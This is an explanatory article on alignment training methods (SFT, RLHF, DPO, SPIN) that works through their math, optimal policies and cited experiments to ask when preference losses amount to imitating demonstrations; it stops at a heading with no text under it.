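# When preference optimization is really imitation: what alignment training teaches a model about values

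## What is the difference between learning a preference and copying examples?

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labeled as better than the other. Developers use it late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to make its answers more helpful, less harmful and closer to what people want. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Both usually follow supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on a demonstration set, a fixed collection of prompts with example answers.

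Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrations. At best, the model produces answers with the same frequencies as the demonstration set. Preference optimization is more ambitious because it aims to learn a ranking of answers that also applies to answers nobody demonstrated. Whether a method achieves this depends on its mathematics and on where its preference pairs come from. The difference between imitating answers and learning a preference matters most for a model's value content, meaning what it supports, opposes, refuses or favors as a result of training.

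### One question and ten answers

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as an example of a prompt that calls for a normative judgment. "What is the current immigration rate?" is about the same topic but calls only for a fact.

Suppose a demonstration set holds ten answers to the first question. Six lay out considerations on both sides without taking a side, three argue for keeping the gates open, and one argues for closing them. A model could learn these frequencies and give a two-sided answer 60 percent of the time, an open-gates answer 30 percent and a closed-gates answer 10 percent. Or it could learn what makes one answer better than another. Perhaps the people who compared the ten preferred any answer that met the strongest objection to its own position, whatever that position was. Unlike the frequencies, that standard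 can be used to judge an eleventh answer that resembles none of the ten.

The two lessons can conflict. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A language model ought to know about it, but its developers do not want the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Learning a preference and copying examples can also be hard to tell apart from a model's behavior. Bhatia and colleagues measure a model's value on a topic by sampling answers, classifying each as supporting, neutral or opposing, and averaging the results into three probabilities. A model that copied its stances and a model that learned to prefer them could have the same probabilities, so measuring stances alone cannot show which kind of learning took place.

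### Why supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning

In this field, a policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over answers. Given a prompt x, the model assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y | x). The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*).

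SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated answers by minimizing the average of −log π(y | x) over the demonstration set. To see where this leads, write p(y | x) for the frequency of each answer among the demonstrations. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is then

KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x) − Σ p(y | x) log π(y | x)

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum involves only the data, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss. Any change to the model that lowers the loss therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the ideal result of SFT is a model that reproduces the demonstrated frequencies.

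If we treat each of the three kinds of answer in the immigration example as a single answer, a model that matches the 60/30/10 split has a loss of about 0.90. A model that gives the two-sided answer 98 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time has a loss of about 1.85. SFT would move the second model toward the split even if every reader preferred the two-sided answer.

*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) equates SFT with behavior cloning, a classical form of imitation learning in which a learner fits a policy to an expert's recorded actions. The equivalence applies to the ideal optimum, but Zeng and colleagues note that models this complicated cannot minimize the training objective exactly. At best, a real model produces responses about as often as they appear in the demonstrations.

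People use their judgment when they choose which answers to include in the SFT dataset, but the loss has no term for that judgment. An excellent answer counts as much as a mediocre one, and an answer that appears twice counts double.

### From comparisons to scores

To learn an ordering, one needs comparisons and a way of turning them into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which statisticians also use to rank chess players and sports teams. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

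P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by imagining a judge who perceives each score with a random error and picks whichever answer then looks better. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same number to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities.

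A reward model is a neural network that produces such scores. Developers commonly build one from a language model, replacing the final layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single number. They then train it on pairs, minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A pair adds about 0.13 to the loss when the chosen answer leads by 2, and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an ordinary classification problem.

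Scores make it possible to predict the outcomes of comparisons that were never made. In a sports league, for example, they can be used to predict the result between two teams that have never met. A reward model takes text as input, so it can also score an answer that appears in none of the compared pairs. That score may be wrong, but a table of frequencies from the raw comparisons would provide no score for the answer.

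The model assumes that the judges' preferences fit on a single scale, which is doubtful for contested values. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three people and three answers. One person ranks the answers 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. Each ranking is consistent, yet a two-thirds majority prefers answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1. No set of scores can represent this cycle of majority preferences. A reward model trained on the pooled judgments will still produce scores, but they won't match the preferences of anyone in the group.

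### The RLHF objective and its best policy

RLHF trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model while staying near a reference model π₀, a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize

(average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

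The parameter β controls how heavily training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy could collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

A few lines of algebra give the best possible policy. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log[π/π₀] − r/β. Because r/β equals log exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one logarithm, log[π / (π₀ exp(r/β))]. The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its actual sum, Z(x), makes it one:

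π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π⋆) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when π equals π⋆. The best policy is therefore π⋆. It gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as a rule for updating beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

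If the reference model has the 60/30/10 split and the reward model scores the two-sided answer 1 and the other two 0, the best policy depends on β. At β = 10 it barely differs from the reference model, with a split of 62/28/9. At β = 1 it gives the two-sided answer 80 percent of the time, and at β = 0.1 more than 99.99 percent. This differs from copying because the demonstrated frequencies no longer determine the outcome.

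Some copying survives, however. At every setting of β, the open-gates answer remains three times as common as the closed-gates answer, because the two have equal scores. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) proves that the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between answers with equal rewards, whatever β is. So when judges are indifferent between two stances, even flawless RLHF leaves the stances' relative frequency as SFT set it.

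When two answers have different rewards, β determines how much a higher reward can offset a lower starting probability. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, an answer with reward 0.75 starts out nearly seven times as probable as an answer with reward 1.0, and the higher-reward answer becomes the more probable one only when β falls below about 0.13. With β at 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally probable answers more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. When β is this low, tiny differences in a reward model's scores can determine which stance a model takes every time.

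### How DPO follows from RLHF

DPO reaches for the same optimum without training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for π⋆ and solve it for the reward, by taking logarithms and rearranging:

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

An answer's reward is thus β times the logarithm of how much more probable the best policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is the obstacle, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains expresses the judges' preferences through the policy alone:

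P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π⋆(A | x)/π₀(A | x)] − β log[π⋆(B | x)/π₀(B | x)])

The final step puts the model in training, π, in the place of π⋆ and adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(β log[π(chosen | x)/π₀(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x)/π₀(rejected | x)])

This loss has the same form as the reward model's, with the policy's own log-ratios as the scores. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the scores put the pair in the wrong order. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

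The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less probable, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF. Suppose both answers start at 10 percent, and training lowers the chosen one to 8 percent and the rejected one to 1 percent. The loss is lower because the gap has widened, but 11 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair.

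The loss doesn't control where that probability goes. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50 percent each and the third zero, and in the only training pair, the first answer is chosen and the second is rejected. RLHF puts all the probability on the first answer. But the DPO loss is just as low for a policy that puts much of the probability on the third, which doesn't appear in the training data. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions under idealized assumptions, but the solutions can differ in this way when the training pairs cover few of the possible answers.

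### Two directions of KL divergence

KL(p ‖ π) and KL(π ‖ p) are different quantities. The KL divergence is called forward when the target distribution comes first, as in SFT, and reverse when the model comes first, as in RLHF's distance from π⋆.

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes the asymmetry between forward and reverse KL. Under forward KL, the penalty for an answer that occurs in the target grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so the model has to cover everything in the target. Under reverse KL, an answer the model never gives adds no penalty, however common it is in the target, so the model can concentrate on a few answers.

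*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) includes a standard illustration in which the target distribution has two peaks but the model can form only one. One peak could represent people who want the gates open and the other people who want them closed, with almost nobody in between. Fitting the model by forward KL produces a broad peak that covers both groups and puts a lot of probability between them, on answers that hardly anyone gave. Fitting it by reverse KL produces a narrow peak over one group.

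This picture depends on the model being too simple to match its target. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that a sufficiently flexible model can form both hills, and then either direction leads to the target itself. They attribute narrow answers in RLHF mainly to the target, because with a small β, π⋆ is already concentrated on the highest-scoring answers. Xiao and colleagues put more weight on direction because real training never has complete data or unlimited computation, and they argue that short of the optimum, forward KL overstates rare answers while reverse KL favors high-reward ones. Both points can be true. But a model that keeps to a single stance on immigration may do so because its target was narrow, so the direction of the divergence is not enough to explain it.

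### Judged pairs and source-labeled pairs

The formulas for reward models and DPO use responses already labeled "chosen" and "rejected", but those labels come from two quite different processes.

In a judged pair, a person or a model has compared the two answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes making DPO data this way for LLM-jp-4, a family of language models. For each prompt, the developers sampled four answers from their own SFT model and had another language model score them. For most of the data, it rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. All four answers came from the same model, so the label could only reflect something about the answers themselves. It could still reflect length instead of quality, so the developers also discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long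 as the other.

In a source-labeled pair, the label depends on who wrote each answer. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety dataset in which a human-written refusal was always the chosen answer and the SFT model's own response was always the rejected one. The model assigned low probability to the wording of the human refusals, and training toward them inflated its refusal rate and made it lose earlier abilities. The developers also tried refusals that the SFT model had written under a special instruction, and these taught it to refuse unsafe requests without the side effects. Both sets had a refusal as the chosen answer but differed in who wrote it and how it was worded, which suggests that the first model was learning to imitate a writer as well as to refuse.

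Source labels rest on a judgment about each source as a whole, not about each answer. Someone decided that human refusals were worth having, and *DCRM* (2025), a study of preference datasets, describes a common practice of always taking the chosen answer from the model with the stronger overall ranking. If the weaker model gives the better answer to some prompt, the label for that pair is wrong, and the data contains no sign of the error. Any regular difference between the two sources, in length, tone or recurring phrases, will also predict the label as well as quality does.

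### Three tests

Three tests help to separate imitation from preference learning. They can disagree about the same model.

The optimum test is a mathematical check of whether the policy that minimizes the training loss matches the distribution of the example answers. It does for SFT. The optimal policy for RLHF is instead the reference model reweighted by reward, which can put nearly all its probability on an answer that was rare among the examples. The test applies to ideal training with unlimited data, and a real run may stop well short of the optimum.

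The label test, which concerns the data, is whether the labels in a pair would stay with the same texts if the authors were swapped. If so, the labels reflect a judgment of the answers. If they would move with the authors, the pair is source-labeled, and the labels give even a loss designed for preferences no information beyond who wrote each text.

The reach test requires an experiment. One version checks whether the trained model ranks answers unlike any in its data as the original judges would. Another checks whether training has improved the model's own answers, by those judges' standard, in cases the examples did not cover. A method can pass in theory and still fail this test, because a reward model's scores become less reliable as answers differ more from the pairs it was trained on. The failure is starker in DPO's toy case, where the policy ranks the one pair it saw correctly but gives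 most of its probability to an answer no one has judged.

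## When does a preference loss turn into plain imitation?

A preference loss comes close to plain imitation when the chosen answers are a fixed demonstration set and the rejected answers are fresh samples from the model in training. Every pair is then labeled by source, so the model's own answer counts as worse even when a reader would prefer it. The loss has the same form as in DPO with judged pairs, but the model ends up giving answers at or near their frequencies in the demonstrations, as it would with SFT.

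How closely the model matches the demonstrated frequencies depends on β and on when the developers draw the rejected answers. If they draw them once and keep training on them, the same loss can push the model far beyond those frequencies.

### Self-play fine-tuning

The best-known method of this kind is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed it as a way to get more out of a demonstration set without collecting any judgments. SPIN starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. For each prompt in the demonstration set, the model writes an answer of its own. The demonstration becomes the chosen answer and the model's answer becomes the rejected one. A copy of the model then trains on these pairs with the loss

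−log σ(β log[π(demonstration | x)/πₜ(demonstration | x)] − β log[π(sample | x)/πₜ(sample | x)])

Here πₜ is the model at the start of the round. It generates the rejected answers and serves as the reference model. In the next round, the newly trained model takes over both roles.

This is the DPO loss with source labels and a reference model that changes every round. Chen and colleagues derive it from a two-player game. The first player tries to score the demonstrations above the model's samples. The second player writes answers and tries to earn high scores, while a KL penalty keeps it near πₜ. Its objective is the RLHF objective, with the first player's score in place of a reward model. The same algebra that turns RLHF into DPO shows that the new model's log-ratios can serve as the first player's scores, so a single network can play both parts.

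Chen and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. They interpret the first player's score as its degree of belief that an answer came from the demonstrations.

### Why training can stop only at the demonstrations

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN comes to rest when the model matches the demonstrations and, under certain conditions, nowhere else.

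Suppose the model already gives every answer as often as the demonstrators do. Then for any two answers A and B, pairs with A chosen are exactly as common as pairs with B chosen. If training moves the scores apart in favor of A, the loss falls on half of these pairs but rises by more on the other half. With a score gap of 1, the two losses are 0.31 and 1.31, which average 0.81, while a gap of zero gives 0.69 for both. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model stays as it is.

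Now suppose the model does not match. Chen and colleagues compare the loss of πₜ with the loss of a model that reproduces the demonstrations perfectly. When β is small, the perfect imitator has the lower loss, by an amount proportional to

KL(p ‖ πₜ) + KL(πₜ ‖ p)

where p is again the distribution of the demonstrations. This sum adds up both directions of the divergence, so as long as the two distributions differ at all, some other model has a lower loss and training has somewhere to go.

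The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to match the demonstrations exactly. It also shows where training can stop but not that training gets there, which matters when β is small.

### SPIN's results

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on zephyr-7b-sft-full, a model with about 7 billion parameters. It is small and weak by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The demonstrations were 50,000 examples from UltraChat200k, the same dataset used for the model's SFT. The researchers describe distinguishing the model's responses from human ones, but OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues, so in practice SPIN trained the model to distinguish its own writing from that of other language models.

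The model's average on the six benchmarks of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after one round, then to 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 over the next three. Most of the total gain came from grade-school mathematics (26.76 to 38.97) and from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (43.73 to 54.90). The shrinking gains are consistent with a model approaching the point where further training no longer changes it. But smaller gains were to be expected anyway, because Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised β from 0.1 to 5 for the last one.

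Another pass of SFT over the same dataset lowered the average to 57.23. DPO on about 62,000 GPT-4-judged pairs brought the original model's average to 61.31, less than SPIN reached in two rounds. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO on those pairs after SPIN had leveled off, the average rose by another 0.89 points. The judged pairs evidently supplied something the source labels had not, although they also included new prompts and answers.

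Alami, Abubaker and colleagues found SPIN less steady in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024). They noticed that the official code, unlike the published algorithm, draws the rejected answers equally from the two previous models, which seems to stabilize training. They also added a second KL penalty that ties each round to the original model. When they tested this version on a 2-billion-parameter model, drawing from the two previous models gave an average score of 47.60 after three rounds, compared with 46.69 when drawing only from the latest one.

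Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran SPIN for five rounds from the same starting model as Chen and colleagues. Its average score on ten benchmarks peaked at 41.14 in the third round and fell to 40.62 by the fifth. SFT on the full dataset, which had four times as many examples, reached 42.01. Their successor to SPIN, T-SPIN, reached 43.47. It adds a third answer to each pair, generated by the model as it was before the first round. T-SPIN trains the model to score demonstrations above current samples and current samples above the original ones, an ordering still based entirely on the source of each answer.

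Wang and colleagues trace the instability to the end of training, when a sample can be identical to the demonstration. The loss on such a pair is the same for every model, so the model learns nothing from it. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Chen and colleagues, because two open-ended answers are rarely identical, and pairs of different texts still keep a model that already matches the demonstrations from drifting away. But the signal weakens as the model gets closer to the demonstrations, so chance differences between samples affect it more.

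### With a linear loss, SPIN is SFT

If SPIN and SFT have the same ideal result, one might expect them to differ at least in how they get there. Swamy and colleagues prove that for one variant of SPIN even the steps are the same on average. The variant replaces −log σ(gap) with −gap, so that the loss is a straight line. Its gradient, the direction in which a training step changes the model, then has two parts:

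−β ∇log π(demonstration | x) + β ∇log π(sample | x)

The first part is the SFT gradient multiplied by β. The second pushes down the probability of whatever the model has just written. Averaged over the model's own samples, it becomes

Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the fact that the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. The rest follows because the probabilities sum to 1 however the model changes, so pushing down one answer pushes up all the others. Common answers are sampled more often, so they are pushed down more often, while rare answers are pushed up by nearly every sample. Over many samples, these effects cancel. Swamy and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning in which every answer earns a reward of 1, so the model has nothing to learn because no answer does better than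 any other.

The theorem needs no assumption about how flexible the model is, unlike the result on RLHF and DPO, but it does need the samples to come from the current model. SPIN draws samples only once per round, so they are out of date after the round's first training step. The pressure to lower their probability then no longer cancels out, and with a linear loss it does not weaken as training continues. Chen and colleagues avoided the linear loss because it has no lower limit, so training could drive the scores of the rejected answers toward minus infinity.

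Even with the usual logistic loss, the first step of each SPIN round has the same average direction as SFT. At that point the new model and πₜ are identical, so every score is zero and every pair gets the same weight of one half. SPIN's updates differ from SFT's only later in the round.

### What DPO converges to when labels follow the source

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive DPO's optimal policy without assuming that the labels reflect anyone's preferences. They assume only that, for each prompt, the chosen answers come from a distribution p and the rejected answers come independently from a distribution q. This assumption fits demonstrations paired with model samples, because neither answer depends on the other.

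One can derive their result by counting pairs. The pair in which A is chosen and B is rejected has frequency p(A)q(B), and the reverse pair has frequency p(B)q(A). Among all the pairs that contain both answers, A is the chosen one in a share of

p(A)q(B) / [p(A)q(B) + p(B)q(A)] = σ(log[p(A)/q(A)] − log[p(B)/q(B)])

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with log(p/q) as the score of each answer. Source-labeled pairs therefore always fit on a single scale, and the cycles that can arise when people vote on answers cannot arise here. The DPO loss is lowest when the model predicts these shares correctly. For that, β log(π/π₀) has to equal log(p/q), apart from a constant for each prompt. Solving for the policy gives

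π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · [p(y | x)/q(y | x)]^(1/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the RLHF optimum with log(p/q) in place of the reward.

The formula covers only answers that occur in the pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that a policy can minimize the DPO loss no matter how it treats all other answers. This is how probability could shift to a third answer that nobody had judged in DPO's toy case. Fresh samples largely fix this problem. If the model shifts probability to an answer that no demonstrator gave, that answer soon appears among the rejected ones, and training lowers its probability again.

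### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the demonstrators give them with frequencies 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The demonstrators favor the second answer, giving it twice as often as the reference model does.

If the developers draw the rejected answers from the reference model, q equals π₀ and the ratios p/q are 0.4, 2 and 1. With β at 1, the formula multiplies each reference probability by its ratio, which gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the same as the demonstrated frequencies. Pan and colleagues point out that whenever β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the best DPO policy is the distribution of the chosen answers.

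With β at 0.1, a more common setting, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power. The ratio of 2 becomes 1,024, the ratio of 0.4 becomes about 0.0001, and the ratio of 1 stays at 1. After rescaling, the second answer has a probability of 99.9 percent. The demonstrators gave that answer 60 percent of the time, so this model doesn't imitate them. It exaggerates the difference between them and the reference model.

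Now suppose the developers redraw the rejected answers from the current model before every training step and keep the reference model fixed. Each step treats the latest samples as given. It takes no account of how changing the model will change the samples that come later. Training settles when the model is already the best policy for pairs that contain its own samples, which means that the formula must hold with π in the place of q:

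π = π₀ · (p/π)^(1/β) / Z

Multiplying both sides by π^(1/β) and taking the appropriate root gives

π ∝ π₀^(β/(1+β)) · p^(1/(1+β))

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling." The result is a weighted geometric average of the reference model and the demonstrations. With β at 0.1, the demonstrations have a weight of 10/11 and the reference model a weight of 1/11. Before rescaling, the three answers come to about 0.217, 0.563 and 0.200. Dividing by their sum, 0.981, puts the second answer at 57.4 percent.

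| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Demonstrations | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Rejected answers from the reference model, β = 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Rejected answers from the reference model, β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Rejected answers from the current model, β = 0.1 | 22.2% | 57.4% | 20.4% |

A smaller β drives the policy to an extreme when the rejected answers come from the reference model. When they are freshly sampled from the model being trained, a smaller β instead brings the policy closer to the demonstrations, because any answer the model starts to overuse also becomes more common among the rejected answers.

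### How SPIN can overshoot

In SPIN, the model at the start of a round both supplies the rejected answers and serves as the reference. Putting πₜ in both places in the formula gives the update that Chen and colleagues derive for a round that trains all the way to its optimum:

πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ · (p/πₜ)^(1/β)

The SPIN paper notes that the update tends to raise the probability of answers the model gives too rarely and lower that of answers it gives too often, and concludes that SPIN naturally converges to the demonstrations. The update moves in the right direction, but it overshoots when β is small. In the three-answer example, a full round at β = 0.1 takes the second answer from 30 percent to 99.9 percent, well past the target of 60. The second answer is now too common and the first almost never appears, so the next round overcorrects and puts nearly all the probability on the first answer, which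 the demonstrators gave only 20 percent of the time.

Apart from a constant, each full round multiplies the model's error relative to the demonstrations, log(πₜ/p), by 1 − 1/β. At β = 0.1 the factor is −9, so the error changes sign and grows ninefold. At β = 1 the factor is zero, and the model matches the demonstrations after one round. At β = 5 the factor is 0.8, and the second answer would move only from 30 to 36 percent. Repeated full rounds converge only if β is greater than one half.

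Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in every round but the last, and their scores rose instead of swinging back and forth. This is probably because they trained for only two passes over the data in each round, at a low learning rate, and stopped well short of the optimum. A measurement by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. In the second round of their SPIN run, the demonstrations had higher scores than the model's samples, but the model still assigned them lower probability. The scores measure how much training has changed an answer's probability since the start of the round, and the change was too small to make the demonstrations more probable than the samples.

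A partial overshoot might also explain why SPIN helped where another pass of SFT did not. SFT can only bring the model closer to the demonstrations, whereas SPIN with a small β amplifies their differences from the model's current answers. If those differences are mostly in quality, some exaggeration could be useful. Chen and colleagues' experiments don't isolate the cause.

### Testing the reduction to SFT

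Pan and colleagues extend the argument for the linear loss to the usual DPO loss. They consider online DPO with fixed chosen answers and rejected answers from the current model, and they show that when β is small, each training step goes in nearly the same average direction as a step on

SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

DPO weights each pair by σ(score of the rejected answer − score of the chosen answer). When the scores are close, this weight is near one half for every pair, and the samples cancel as in the linear case. The first correction to that approximation adds the KL penalty and slightly changes the weight of the SFT term. With β at 0.1, the penalty has only a twentieth of the weight of the SFT loss.

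The approximation holds only when the gap between the scores is small, and a small β doesn't guarantee this for long answers because log-ratios add up over tokens. If training has moved two answers apart by 30 in log-probability, the gap in scores at β = 0.1 is 3 and the weight drops to about 0.05. Demonstrations the model has already learned then get less weight than in SFT, but no term in the loss measures how good they are.

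To test the prediction, Pan and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, collected five answers to each prompt in two datasets, and ranked the answers with a separate reward model. They then compared online DPO, with the best answer as the chosen one, to continued SFT on the same best answers. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, corrected for length. The starting model scored 12.7 on it. With the UltraFeedback dataset, online DPO reached 37.6 and continued SFT 35.8. With the smaller Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

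On four other benchmarks, the two methods' scores were within a point of each other. Online DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so the reduction to SFT is close but probably not exact. None of these benchmarks measures stances, so similar scores don't show whether the two models hold the same values.

Continued SFT helped here but hurt in Chen and colleagues' experiments, probably because the demonstrations were different. Chen and colleagues reused examples the model had already trained on, while Pan and colleagues used new answers that a reward model had picked as the best of five.

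### Do the rejected answers matter?

If online DPO is nearly SFT, the quality of the chosen answers should matter much more than that of the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary DPO with fixed pairs. They first kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer, then kept the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen answer. The AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

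| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen answer moved it by 10.7.

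Improving the chosen answer also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues ran further experiments to separate the two effects. In one comparison, they raised the chosen answers by about 3 points on the reward model's scale and raised the rejected answers along with them to keep the gap nearly constant. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 21.3 to 28.4. In another, they left the chosen answers alone and made the rejected ones about 3 points worse, and the score rose only from 28.4 to 29.2.

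In the formula for the optimum, p and q have equal and opposite effects, so the formula by itself doesn't predict this asymmetry. Pan and colleagues argue that two sets of rejected answers can lead to similar policies if they differ mainly where chosen answers are rare, because the ratio p/q is low there either way. The rejected answers matter when they closely resemble the chosen ones, since the ratio is then near 1 everywhere and the model learns almost nothing from the pairs.

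Chen and colleagues concede that training toward fixed demonstrations limits how good a SPIN model can become, and Pan and colleagues conclude the same for online DPO. The limit is less strict when the rejected answers are fixed too, because the ratio p/q can then favor answers better than those from either source. Delta learning, for example, improves a model by training it on pairs of weak answers.

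### The implicit reward detects who wrote the text

In DPO, the quantity β log(π/π₀) acts as an implicit reward. With judged pairs, it estimates how much the judges like an answer. With demonstrations as chosen answers and model samples as rejected ones, its ideal value is log(p/q), which has a different meaning. Shuffle equal numbers of demonstrations and samples and pick out one text y. The probability that a demonstrator wrote it is

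p(y) / [p(y) + q(y)] = σ(log[p(y)/q(y)])

The implicit reward is therefore the log-odds that the text came from the demonstrators. It is a detector of authorship, and the best possible one if training reaches the optimum.

A detector rewards differences between the sources, so an answer that most demonstrators give earns no reward if the model already produces it equally often. In the demonstration set on immigration, the split between two-sided, open-gates and closed-gates answers is 60/30/10. Suppose the reference model's split is 50/45/5. The closed-gates answer is the rarest among the demonstrators, but it has the highest ratio of demonstrator frequency to model frequency, at two to one. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces the closed-gates answer 94 percent of the time, even though only one demonstrator in ten holds that view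 and nobody judged it to be better.

Sampling fresh rejected answers prevents this. In the same example, it leads to a split of about 59/31/9, close to the demonstrators' own. Which of the two results a developer gets depends on how often the training code refreshes the rejected answers, not on anyone's opinion on immigration.

Differences in style affect training in the same way as differences in substance. Suppose the demonstrators take each stance on immigration as often as the model does, but half of their answers contain a bulleted list and only a tenth of the model's do. Whatever its stance, an answer with a list then has a ratio of 5 (0.5/0.1), and one without a list has a ratio of about 0.56 (0.5/0.9). Training would teach the model to write lists without changing its views on immigration. Surface differences like this are often easier to detect than differences in judgment, so the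 model may well learn them first.

Examples from Chen and colleagues' own runs show how hard the two are to separate. One prompt asked how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compared with that in nearby towns. The demonstration disclaimed access to recent data and referred the user to official statistics. Before SPIN, the model answered that Horsham was growing significantly faster. After three rounds, it opened with a disclaimer much like the demonstrator's, then cited a report and gave growth rates to a tenth of a percent. The model had picked up the disclaimer but not the caution behind it. This is a single example, and in another the trained model did drop percentages it had invented before training.

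Source labels also affect the reward for answers that no demonstrator gave. A reward model trained on judgments of the ten immigration answers could give a high reward to an eleventh that met the judges' standard better than any of them. An ideal source detector would give that answer the lowest possible reward, because its p is zero. Real networks penalize such answers less because they generalize between similar texts. Kim and colleagues found that a training step on a single pair also raised the probability of an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one. But the eleventh answer gains only to the extent that it reads like something the demonstrators would have written.

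Judgment can still influence this kind of training through the choice of demonstrations. The chosen answers in the online DPO test were good because a reward model had ranked five candidates for every prompt before training began. Training with the preference loss then taught the model to imitate those answers, as SFT would have.

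## Is RLHF itself a way of imitating the chosen answers?

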